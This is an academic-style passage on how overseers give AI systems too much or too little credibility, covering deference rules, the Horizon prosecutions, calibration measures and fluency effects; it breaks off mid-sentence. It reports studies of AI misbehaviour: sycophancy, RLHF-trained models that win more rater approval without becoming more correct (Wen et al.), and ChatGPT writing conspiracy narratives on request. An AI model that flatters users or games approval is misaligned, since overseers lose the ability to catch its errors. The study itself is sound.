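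But a mistake can last without a bad motive. Overseers who trust a system check it less and so find fewer of its errors. Lange suggests another mechanism: because these systems do well overall, users may assume that the AI has already taken their own reasons into account. A doctor who notices the swollen calf herself might think that the system must have allowed for it, and so stay confident when the swelling should have made her doubt the system. Convenience may also play a part. An engineer with far more code to approve than she can read has a motive to believe a report that the code is fine. Her motive is a kind of investment in the belief, but it is very different from the contempt of Tom Robinson's jury.

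The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that overseers can give an AI system a credibility excess by applying to it a generalisation that works for people. Experiments on fluency and automation bias can show how stubbornly overseers do this, but even if they were very stubborn, it would be prejudice only in a loose sense of the word.

### How far to believe a machine

None of this shows that overseers should generally believe AI systems less. Some systems are more accurate than the people who use them, and distrusting those would also be a mistake.

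Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, proposes judging language models by their credibility instead of their trustworthiness. He uses "credibility" to mean a quality of the source, while Miranda Fricker uses it to mean the hearer's judgment. Philosophers commonly define trustworthiness as reliability plus goodwill, and a language model has no goodwill. Trustworthy AI could instead be defined as AI that conforms to human values, but Löschke doubts that all of those values are relevant to, for example, a program that gives financial advice. A credible adviser knows the subject and aims at the truth, but may leave the final decision to others, as a virologist can predict infections without telling a government whether to close schools.

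Löschke accepts that a language model can't aim at anything, so he looks for features that could take the place of aims. A credible model would present information without pushing the user towards a decision, would not just tell users what they want to hear, and would mark the limits of its expertise. Developers can sensibly try to build in these features, but overseers shouldn't take them as proof of accuracy. Training can make a model sound restrained and mention its limits whether or not its answers improve, and readers may then believe it more because it sounds careful.

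Philosophers also disagree about what hearers should do with an authority's verdict once they have identified the authority. *Preemptionists* hold that the verdict should replace the hearer's own reasons. Lange sets out their main argument, which compares track records. Suppose a system is right in 90% of cases and a doctor working alone is right in 75%. If she always follows the system, she will be right 90% of the time. If she overrules it whenever she disagrees, she will be right 75% of the time. Overruling it only sometimes helps only if she can tell when she is likely to be right and the system wrong.

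Lange and Löschke both prefer a *total evidence* view, on which the system's verdict is one reason, perhaps a very weighty one, to set beside the others. Löschke's main ground is that people should keep meaningful control of their decisions. That is a reason for people to decide, but it doesn't make their beliefs more accurate. Lange offers an argument about accuracy: even a very reliable authority can miss something that a less expert person knows. He would have users defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, and withhold or revisit their deference in any of four situations:

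- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated;
- evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

The nurse's report is evidence of the last kind, so the doctor shouldn't simply defer. But she has to realise that the system knew nothing about the calf. Lange's conditions would be much easier to apply if such systems listed the facts they had been given.

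### The person whose word is displaced

Lackey denies that questions of justice arise in judging most non-persons. If a woman gives her beliefs about coffee cups the credibility they deserve and her beliefs about computers more than they deserve, she does the cups no injustice. That seems right, but on the ward one of the two sources is a nurse, and it makes little difference to him whether the excess credibility that hurts him goes to a consultant or to a program.

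Gonzales Rose (2024), in *A Critical Perspective on Testimonial Injustice*, uses the term *transferred epistemic harm* for cases where a hearer believes one speaker too much and so believes another less, which harms the second speaker. She writes about criminal trials, where a juror often has to choose between a police officer's account and the defendant's.

Picinali (2025), in *Epistemic Injustice in the Criminal Trial*, argues that credibility excess and deficit go together in trials because a defendant is either guilty or innocent. He contrasts this with a historian asking how a war began. One survivor blames state X and another blames state Y, but the war could also have begun by accident. The historian can raise the probability that X started it from a deserved 50% to 60% and leave Y at 20%, because the extra ten points can come from the other possibilities.

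The nurse can lose credibility even though this test implies otherwise. Under the test, "the patient has pneumonia" and "his left calf is bigger than his right" don't conflict, because both could be true. Suppose, for simplicity, that the patient has either pneumonia or a clot, and that half of patients with a clot have a swollen calf, compared with one in twenty with pneumonia. Suppose also that the nurse reports a swelling 90% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't.

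| The doctor's confidence in pneumonia before the nurse speaks | Chance of a clot after his report | Chance that the calf is swollen |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (what the system's record supports) | 28% | 49% |
| 99% (credibility excess) | 3.5% | 34% |

In both rows the doctor has exactly the same opinion of the nurse's reliability. She believes him less in the second row because she is surer of pneumonia, and swelling is rare with pneumonia. Picinali writes that the link between excess and deficit disappears if the two claims don't exclude each other or leave a third possibility open. That is too strong, since it can be enough that one claim makes the other less likely. (Even a 3.5% chance of a clot is a good reason to walk to the bed, but a busy doctor is less likely to go than at 28%.)

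It is harder to say whether the doctor has *wronged* the nurse. Gonzales Rose counts something as testimonial injustice only if identity prejudice leads the hearer to misjudge a speaker as a knower, and this harms someone as a knower. The nurse is harmed in that way, but the doctor has no prejudice against him, and the source she overrates is probably not a knower. He may have a better complaint if she discounts nurses in general, or if she could easily have found out how often the system is wrong and never tried. Otherwise he has suffered a harm that nobody in particular did to him, though it is less serious than the patient's.

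Prejudice is clearer in the cases Kay and colleagues discuss. They argue that generative AI can repeat slurs and falsehoods from its training data, and that this becomes a testimonial injustice when people believe the system over those it discredits. In one of their examples, the company NewsGuard asked ChatGPT in January 2023 to write 100 false narratives. ChatGPT complied with 80 of the requests, including one for the conspiracy theory that the grieving parents of Parkland school shooting victims were paid actors. The theory wrongs the parents, but the test, which Kay and colleagues acknowledge was a simulation, shows what the model would write on request. It doesn't show that any reader believed the model over the parents, which is the credibility excess their account requires.

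Another of their examples involves no malicious user. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 about the same airstrikes in different languages. It reported more deaths from Israeli strikes when asked in Arabic than in Hebrew, and fewer from a Turkish strike when asked in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. Someone who asks in only one language can't see the discrepancy, and may doubt a survivor whose figure differs from the model's.

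Kay and colleagues also describe people losing credibility because AI can fabricate evidence. For example, a candidate for the US Congress falsely claimed that the video of George Floyd's murder was a deepfake. The existence of convincing AI output led someone to give genuine human evidence less credibility, but no AI system received excess credibility.

Bao makes the bolder claim that confident, fluent outputs from language models systematically lower the credibility of competing human testimony. The arithmetic shows how this could happen in a single case, but showing that it happens systematically would require measuring how much people believe a human speaker with and without a contrary answer from an AI system.

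The overseer is the other person harmed. She acts on false beliefs, may be held responsible for the results, and, as Lange warns, may lose some of her expertise through disuse. She can't blame a program for that, but she may have a complaint against its developer or her employer. In *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, Mollema (2025) borrows the philosopher Keith Harris's idea of *epistemic domination*, in which one party can control what evidence another has. A company has that kind of control over the doctor if it knows how often its system errs on patients like hers and doesn't tell her.

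### The Horizon prosecutions

The worst known case of people being disbelieved because of a computer's records involved Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu that the British Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran most branches as small businesses, had to cover any losses they were responsible for. When Horizon showed a shortfall, many said no money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data. The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions.

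Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, saw a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed instructions from the Post Office's helpline. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting in return for prosecutors dropping a theft charge. Seema Misra pleaded not guilty to theft and blamed the software. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution, and the jury convicted Misra in 2010. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to fifteen months in prison.

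In 2019 the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The judge compared the Post Office's defence of the system to maintaining that the earth is flat. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions where the prosecution had depended on Horizon's reliability and had no independent evidence of a loss. Parliament quashed hundreds more through an Act in 2024.

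Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. In the case of Horizon, the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office knew Horizon had serious reliability problems and failed to disclose them to defendants.

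A very reliable system can still provide only weak evidence against one person. Suppose that 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month and the software wrongly reports a large shortfall once in every 10,000 accounts. It is right 99.99% of the time but still produces about fourteen false shortfalls a year. If fourteen sub-postmasters a year steal such sums, a large shortfall with no other evidence is as likely to be a software error as a theft. A juror who hears only that the system is extremely reliable could easily put the chance of theft above 99%.

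Transferred harm describes the sub-postmasters' situation well. Either the money was missing or it wasn't, so the more people believed Horizon's figure, the less they believed the person who denied it. Even a real shortfall didn't prove theft, since it could have come from an honest mistake. Gonzales Rose's condition of identity prejudice fits less well. Prejudice may have played some part, and the Post Office apologised in 2023 for a document in which investigators had classified suspects in racist terms, but the convicted came from many backgrounds. The clearer wrong is that the Post Office, which brought the prosecutions, controlled the evidence and withheld it. Many jurors may have believed Horizon about as much as the evidence before them warranted, but the Post Office can't be excused on that ground because it had evidence they hadn't seen.

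Horizon was not AI, and it produced columns of figures, not prose. The case therefore does not support the premises about human cues and fluent prose. If anything, it supports the rival explanation that people defer to machines because they think of them as objective. It does show that a machine can be believed over hundreds of people even when it has no humanlike manner. Courts also heard about Horizon from human witnesses, including engineers, so some of the misplaced trust was in people who vouched for the system.

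### Too little belief in what AI systems report about themselves

Petruzella is concerned with the opposite error. He argues that people treat AI systems as informants about history or law but dismiss them when they report inner states. People say a chatbot is "just saying that" when it claims to find a problem interesting, but no one says this when it makes a statement about the Battle of Hastings. Petruzella thinks this dismissal has the same structure as testimonial injustice, because the hearer discounts the statement based on what kind of thing made it, before considering anything else about it.

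Petruzella also sees an inconsistency in the usual reason for dismissing a model's reports of feelings, which is that it learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Training shapes denials just as much, yet people tend to accept those. A developer can train a model to claim consciousness, deny it or express uncertainty, and any of the three could then be a product of the training. He calls this the *credibility trap*.

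He asks only that people evaluate AI systems' reports of feelings by the procedures they use for other testimony, and say in advance what evidence would change their minds. He doesn't argue that AI systems have feelings, that anyone has wronged them, or that people should believe the reports.

Petruzella considers a serious reason for trusting a model's statements about history more than its statements about its own feelings. What it says about 1066 comes from the work of historians who studied that year, while what it says about feelings comes from people describing their own, which doesn't show what, if anything, the model feels. Petruzella answers that human reports of pain have no external chain of evidence behind them either, and that people trust AI statements about history mainly because they can check them. He suggests that consistency over time, or correlations between a model's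 reports and its internal workings, might one day provide indirect checks on its reports about itself.

The point about checking seems to count against Petruzella. If credibility should match the evidence about a source on the matter in question, a long record of correct dates supports believing a chatbot about dates but gives very little reason to believe it about feelings. The standard then requires withholding belief from its report of enjoyment, so withholding it is not a credibility deficit. Petruzella is right, though, to object to refusing to consider any possible evidence, and right that self-reports are not all alike. When a model gives answers as 80% certain, anyone can collect a few hundred and check whether about 80% are correct. An overseer who ignores a well-tested confidence figure because "it's only a machine" does give the system a credibility deficit. Fluent talk about feelings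 can also win far more belief than the evidence supports, as Lemoine's reaction to LaMDA shows.

### Whether "credibility excess" only renames miscalibration

A sceptic could say that credibility excess is just an elaborate name for the familiar problem of *miscalibration*, where a person's confidence doesn't match how often she is right. If a doctor is 99% confident in diagnoses that are right 90% of the time, she is overconfident by nine percentage points, and it's not obvious what a theory of injustice adds.

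For one overseer and one machine, the concept of credibility excess adds little to that of miscalibration. Both describe the same gap between the overseer's confidence and the machine's accuracy, and both call for the same correction. This is true even when fluency misleads an overseer who is well calibrated on average. She might be 95% confident in polished answers and 65% confident in clumsy ones when 80% of each are right, but a statistician would find the error by measuring her calibration separately for each style.

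The nurse is harder to fit into the sceptic's description. A study that compares the doctor's confidence in the system with the system's accuracy doesn't measure her trust in the nurse, so it wouldn't show that she now believes a true report from him less. Researchers could measure that too, but they would first have to think of him as a source whose credibility can be affected. Measuring calibration also doesn't show who should have known better. Seema Misra's jurors and the Post Office's managers may have been equally wrong about Horizon, but the managers had evidence that the jurors never saw.

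Terms like "credibility excess" can also mislead because they come from a theory about prejudice. They can suggest that a clinician overseeing an AI system is to blame for being biased, when she may just have had six other patients and no information about the system's error rate.

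## Defining and measuring the excess

Fricker remarks that no precise science governs how much credibility people give one another. To tell whether an overseer believes an AI system too much, an experimenter needs at least two numbers. The first is the system's reliability, r, which is the share of its outputs on a given kind of matter that are right. The second is the credibility the overseer gives it, c, which is how likely she thinks it is to be right on such a matter. When c is greater than r, the credibility excess is c − r.

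A single answer is either right or wrong, so r, the rate at which the system is right, can only be measured over a class of answers, and the excess depends on which class one picks. Suppose a diagnostic system is right about 95% of all chest X-rays but only 80% of those from patients who have just had surgery. If a doctor on a surgical ward is 95% confident in the system, her excess is zero for chest X-rays in general but 15 percentage points for those of surgical patients. The second figure should concern her more because those are the patients she treats.

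Researchers usually have to find c by asking people. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a question with a language model's explanation of its answer, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. A trust questionnaire is less useful here, because researchers can't subtract 90% from a score of five out of seven. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, an observable behavior, and argue that measuring trust doesn't reveal whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance they reviewed, 20 used novices, so the results may not carry over to doctors and engineers.

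### Reliability and evidence

Experiments compare c with r. Fricker's rule, which Lackey calls the *Evidentialist Norm*, compares c with the evidence the hearer has. Write e for the probability that this evidence supports. The measured excess then has two parts:

c − r = (c − e) + (e − r).

The first part is the overseer's departure from her evidence. The second is the amount by which the evidence itself misleads her.

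An overseer can have a large excess of the second kind without being at fault. Suppose a hospital tests a system on 20 past cases and it gets them all right. A doctor who began by treating every value of r, the system's reliability, as equally likely should now expect it to be right on the next case with probability 21/22, or about 95%. But if a hundred hospitals ran this test on a system that is right only 85% of the time, about four would see a perfect score, and their doctors would have an excess of about ten points through bad luck. If one of those doctors became 99% confident because the system's reports were so well written, she would be responsible for the extra four points.

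Conversely, a doctor who has never looked at the system's record might be 85% confident in it because of its prose, and the system might happen to be right 85% of the time. An experiment would find no excess, but she has still broken Fricker's norm, and she would presumably believe a worse system just as much if it wrote as well.

An excess in an experiment therefore doesn't show that participants were careless. Steyvers and colleagues chose their questions to cover the range from low to high model confidence, and GPT-3.5 got 55% of its multiple-choice questions right. Participants who expected higher accuracy may partly have been making a reasonable guess about how the model does on ordinary questions. An experimenter can reduce this ambiguity by telling participants how accurate the system is on the questions they will see. That brings e close to r, so most of the remaining excess can be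 attributed to the participants.

### Calibration and discrimination

An overseer can place too much confidence in polished answers and still have an average excess of zero. This happens if she is 95% confident in polished answers and 65% confident in clumsy ones, when 80% of each are right and half the answers are of each kind. Her 15-point excess on the polished answers cancels her 15-point deficit on the clumsy ones.

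*Expected calibration error* (ECE) exposes this. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by the overseer's confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences without regard to sign:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |c_m − r_m|,

where bin m holds n_m of the N answers. This overseer's ECE is fifteen points. Because the formula ignores signs, it doesn't show whether she believes the system too much or too little.

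*Discrimination* is an overseer's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. One measure is the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that she is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect discrimination scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The overseer who judges by polish also scores 0.5, because polished answers are right no more often than clumsy ones.

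Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination, or the reverse. Someone who gives 75% to every answer from a system that is right 75% of the time has an ECE of zero and an AUC of 0.5. Someone who gives 99% to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one has an AUC of 1 but is far too confident in the wrong answers. An ordinary correlation between confidence and accuracy is a poor substitute for either measure because a person's general answering habits can distort it (Fleming and Lau, 2014, *How to measure metacognition*).

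Steyvers and colleagues compare readers' confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the answer it gives. Users don't normally see this probability. The *calibration gap* is the difference between how well each matches the model's accuracy. The *discrimination gap* is the model's AUC minus the readers', where AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers found both gaps in the models they tested, so the models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers could from the text. But a calibration gap of zero doesn't prove that readers have the right level of confidence, because the model may be as overconfident as they are.

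Most overseers have to accept or reject an answer rather than assign it a probability. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of right answers an overseer accepts, and the *false-acceptance rate*, F, is the share of wrong answers she accepts. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use this pair for cases where a person and an AI system initially disagree. Other papers, including *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), count catching an error as the hit, so a reader comparing hit rates has to check which definition each paper uses.

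Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem in *signal detection theory*, which separates the ability to see a difference from the readiness to say yes. If z turns a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve, the formulas are

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F), and criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a negative criterion means that the overseer accepts readily.

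*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why one accuracy score can't replace these two numbers. Its overseers were five language models, not people, judging restaurant recommendations that were either correct or contained a planted error. The evidence against each error was always in view. When a recommendation came with a longer account of how carefully somebody had checked it, the overseers still caught nearly every error, but the most susceptible one became less accurate because it rejected more of the correct recommendations, 96% compared with 58% when there was no such account.

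### A thousand answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. An overseer whose average confidence in the answers is 97% accepts 882 of the right answers and 80 of the wrong ones. A better model then gets 990 right. She accepts all 1,000 of its answers, and her average confidence is 99%.

| | 90% model | 99% model |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess | 7 points | 0 |
| Right answers accepted | 882 of 900 | 990 of 990 |
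| Wrong answers accepted | 80 of 100 | 10 of 10 |
| Hit rate | 98% | 100% |
| False-acceptance rate | 80% | 100% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 8.3% | 1% |

When the model is 90% accurate, the overseer believes it too much and catches only a fifth of its errors, which lowers the share of wrong answers from 10% to 8.3%. When the model is 99% accurate, her average level of belief is exactly right, but she catches no errors. The accepted answers are much better in the second case only because the model is more accurate.

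Correcting her average confidence in the 90% model wouldn't help much either. If she learned the true figure and took seven points off every estimate, she would still rank the answers in the same order, so her AUC wouldn't change. She might reject more answers, but some of them would be right. One of Fricker's examples is a failure of this kind of checking. A professor asks a junior colleague to criticise a paper before a conference, and he admires her too much to be critical. Even if he knew exactly how often she is right, he would be no use to her if he couldn't find the weak step in this paper.

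(Researchers should be careful with d′ here. It is about 1.2 for the 90% model, but the formula breaks down when H and F are both 100%. The usual repair, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes, adds half an answer to each count and one to each total. With 990 right answers and only ten wrong ones, that produces a d′ of about 1.6, as if the overseer had become a better judge by ceasing to reject anything.)

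Some evidence suggests that real overseers lose more by misjudging when to trust an AI than by trusting it too much overall. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the shortfall into *reliance loss*, from following the AI too often or too seldom, and *discrimination loss*, from following it on the wrong occasions. In one experiment they reanalysed, people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law-school admission test with an AI's advice. Participants followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little, and most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main calculation probably exaggerates what a real person could gain, because the ideal decision-maker in effect learns from the same data that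 are later used to test her. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious calculation led to the same conclusions.

### Overreliance, bias, persuasion and sycophancy

Credibility excess is a state of belief, while *overreliance* is the act of accepting a wrong output. The overseer of the 99% model overrelies ten times with no average excess, and if nothing distinguished those ten answers from the correct ones, she could hardly have done better. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance more narrowly, counting only cases in which a person first has the right answer, then sees wrong advice and switches. By that definition, someone who consults the AI before forming her own view never overrelies, however many errors she accepts.

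*Automation bias* is a tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It often accompanies a credibility excess but can occur without one. For example, a pharmacist may know that her software misses one in ten dangerous drug combinations, yet pass an unflagged prescription without reading it at the end of a long shift. She doesn't overestimate the software's reliability, so telling her its error rate again won't help.

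*Confirmation bias* is the habit of favouring evidence for what one already thinks. People can easily mistake a justified rise in confidence for it. Suppose an engineer suspects that a fault lies in the database, and an AI system agrees. If each is right 80% of the time on such yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, her confidence should rise from 80% to 94%, because they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong only 4% of the time. If the system had disagreed, her confidence should have dropped to 50%. She shows confirmation bias if she accepts the system's agreement but ignores its disagreement, so an experimenter has to observe her response to both.

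*Sycophancy* is a fault in the system, a tendency to agree with whatever view the user has stated. If the engineer's system would have agreed with any suspicion she voiced, its agreement tells her nothing, and at 94% she is fourteen points too confident. An expert user is a harder case, because a system that always agrees with someone who is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time. The user's 95% confidence in the system is then accurate, even though it will never catch one of her mistakes.

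*Persuasion* means changing someone's belief by what one tells them, whether the argument is good or bad. Suppose an AI system writes a memo citing three court cases. A lawyer reads all three and finds that they support the memo's conclusion, but the system has left out a later case that overruled them. Her belief in the conclusion seems to rest on the cases she read, but it also depends on her trust that the system would have included any unfavourable case. So there may be a credibility excess about the memo's completeness, though not about anything stated in it.

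### When to defer

Accepting every answer an AI gives can be rational. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues analysed, people trying to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right in about 87% of disagreements, and a person with no other information should always follow it. Guo and colleagues, using the same experiment, found that even an ideal decision-maker who saw both answers would do only slightly better than one who always followed the AI.

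People in such experiments often defer too little. Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell right answers from wrong ones a little, but they would have gained by switching more often, since the AI was right 77% of the time overall.

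On yes-or-no questions where all mistakes are equally serious, overruling the AI improves the results only if the overseer is right more than half the times she does it. The overseer of the 90% model overruled it 38 times and was right 20 times. If her questions were of this kind, she would finish a thousand reviews with 902 correct answers, against 900 if she had accepted everything. For the same reason, a judge in an oversight experiment can score well by deferring to a good adviser, without detecting any errors. Her overrulings would be right more often if she had information the system lacks, such as the nurse's report of a swollen calf. Having such information is one of Lange's grounds for withholding deference.

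Mistakes rarely cost the same, though. Let accepting a wrong answer cost L and rejecting a right one cost W. An overseer who thinks an answer is right with probability p should accept it when

p > L / (L + W).

If a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong acceptance is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 95%, and the 20 errors that the overseer caught matter far more than the 18 right answers she rejected.

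If an overseer has the same confidence in every answer, a credibility excess changes what she does only when the threshold for accepting an answer without a check lies between the system's reliability, r, and her confidence, c. Suppose she is 97% confident in a system that is right 90% of the time. She is right to accept its answers if the threshold is 50%, and right to check them if it is 99%. But if the threshold is 95%, she accepts answers she should check. An excess of seven points that is harmless when she is choosing a restaurant can therefore be dangerous when she is choosing a drug.

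Signal detection theory gives the same threshold in terms of the signs an overseer looks for in an answer. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) computes it from how common the thing to be detected is and how serious each kind of mistake is. At a threshold of 95%, an overseer needs odds better than 19 to 1 that an answer is right before she accepts it. Before she looks for signs, the odds for the 90% model are 9 to 1, so she should accept an answer only if she sees something at least 2.1 times as common in right answers as in wrong ones. The odds for the 99% model are 99 to 1, so she should accept its answers by default and reject one only if she sees something more than five times as common in wrong answers as in right ones.

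So as models improve, a sensible overseer accepts more of their answers and needs sharper signs to catch the errors that are left.

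## Why fluent text is taken for competence

An overseer who looks for signs that an answer is right will usually start with the writing, because it is easy to inspect. Good writing might persuade her for several reasons. In some experiments, people judged text truer when it was easier to read. Careful prose also used to take skill and effort, so readers had grounds for linking it with knowledge. And developers train language models partly on people's approval, which can push the models towards writing that people already like. The experiments on ease of reading are the oldest and best-known part of this research, but they probably explain the least about how people oversee AI systems.

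### Easy reading and judged truth

Psychologists call the ease with which people take in information *processing fluency*. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, varied it by changing only the colour of the text. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen and asked whether each was true. Statements in blue or red were easy to read, and those in green, yellow or light blue were somewhat harder. The students judged the harder statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones true more often than chance.

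The difference was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of an easy statement would be higher than one of a hard statement about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect may also be less reliable than its reputation suggests. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online experiments in which people read statements in high-contrast text faster than those in low-contrast text but did not judge them truer.

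Repetition has a larger and better established effect. People find a statement easier to process the second time and tend to rate it as truer. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined 51 studies and found an effect of about half a standard deviation. The effect was larger in comparisons between repeated and new statements than in comparisons between people's first and second ratings of the same statement. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covered 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It found an effect of 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, with wide variation between studies.

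But repetition makes a statement familiar as well as easier to read. Someone who recognises a claim may suppose she read it in a newspaper or textbook, which would be some evidence for it. An overseer, by contrast, usually reads an answer only once.

Oppenheimer (2006) comes closer to the overseer's problem in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, because he asked readers to judge the author. In his first experiment, 71 Stanford undergraduates each read part of a personal statement for graduate study in English and decided whether to admit the applicant. Oppenheimer had made some statements harder to read by replacing every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. On a scale from −7 for a confident rejection to 7 for a confident admission, the originals averaged 0.67 and these altered versions −2.1. Versions with a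 third as many replacements fell in between.

Swapping words mechanically also makes writing worse, so Oppenheimer did the reverse and replaced the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7, compared with 4.26 for the original. In another experiment, 39 students read one of two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. Those who read the simpler translation rated the author as more intelligent, by 0.9 points if they knew it was Descartes and by 0.7 if they didn't. Knowing the author was Descartes raised the rating by about 1.7 points, twice as much as the simpler translation did.

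These experiments all point the same way, but each is thin. By the usual calculation, the test statistics Oppenheimer reports give p-values of about 0.09 for the personal statements, 0.06 for Descartes and 0.05 for the abstract. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect, and psychologists conventionally want it below 0.05.)

Readers can also discount ease when they see where it comes from. In Oppenheimer's last experiment, people who could see an obvious and irrelevant reason why a text was hard to read overcorrected for it. *Reversing the Truth Effect* suggests that this kind of flexibility is possible because people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth, since the two tend to go together in ordinary life. In one of its experiments, a learning phase changed how ease and truth were related, and the usual effect reversed. In another,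 people learned that statements in easily read colours tended to be false, and then rated repeated statements as less true, although colour had nothing to do with the repetition.

### When good writing was expensive

If people learned to treat fluency as a sign of competence, it matters what they had the chance to learn. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how an act that takes effort can carry information about a person's ability, provided that it takes capable people less effort than others. For example, a strong programmer might write a well-tailored application letter in twenty minutes, while a weak one would need two hours. If a better chance at the job is worth about an hour of anyone's time, only the strong programmer will write one. An employer can then tell the two apart by their letters, even if the job involves no letter-writing.

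Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied written proposals as a signal of workers' effort on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off coding jobs and freelancers apply with a short proposal and an asking price. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before such models came into wide use, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as asking for $26 less. Most of these jobs drew bids between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to favor tailored proposals, because they reflected more effort, and workers who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully.

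After language models spread, employers on a job site became much less willing to pay for a tailored proposal. Among proposals that workers wrote with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort. Tailoring also stopped predicting whether a hired worker would finish the job.

To estimate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to the earlier data and then removed the written proposals from it. Employers in this simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Workers' visible characteristics, including their reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so employers had little else to judge them by. These changes in hiring are simulated, not observed, and assume that proposals carry no information at all.

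In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied what happened when the same website gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The letters became better tailored, and the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. Part of that fall could have happened without any change in employers' behavior, because tailoring varies less when most letters are well tailored. But the fall was larger among experienced employers, and employers began to rely more on work histories, which suggests that they had noticed the change in the letters.

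People can therefore stop trusting polished writing once it takes little effort to produce. Employers on Freelancer.com are unusually well placed to do so, though, because many of them hire repeatedly, and they soon find out whether the website they paid for works and lose money when they choose badly. But a doctor may never hear that a diagnosis was wrong, and an engineer who skips a check doesn't see the error it would have revealed.

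An overseer who trusts a language model's polished prose as much as a human author's gives the model too much credibility. For illustration, suppose that human authors write polished prose in 80% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones, and that a language model does so in 98% and 97%. If right and wrong answers are equally likely beforehand, a polished answer has an 80% chance of being right when a human wrote it, but only about a 50% chance when the model did, because 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.97) ≈ 0.50. Applying the human figure to the model gives a credibility excess of about 30 percentage points.

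Even odds are a low starting estimate for current models. If the overseer correctly assumes the model is right 90% of the time, the old rule multiplies her odds of 9 to 1 by four, giving 36 to 1, or about 97%. Her confidence is then only seven points too high. But she now expects about one polished answer in 37 to be wrong when the true figure is about one in ten, so she may decide that checking isn't worth her time.

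### Training on human approval

Raters who favour smooth answers push a language model towards smoothness, but they may have started with a perfectly sensible rule. If the model's smooth answers really were right more often at first, it was reasonable to prefer them. Training then spreads smoothness to answers that would otherwise have been clumsy, including wrong ones, and the rule stops working while the raters are still using it. (This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.)

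In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how this affects raters. Their models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even then. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 raters had the story but only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it.

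The training used stand-ins for human approval. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments on the same kind of task and the other to users' general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

The raters approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, although the share of correct outputs barely changed. They also made more mistakes:

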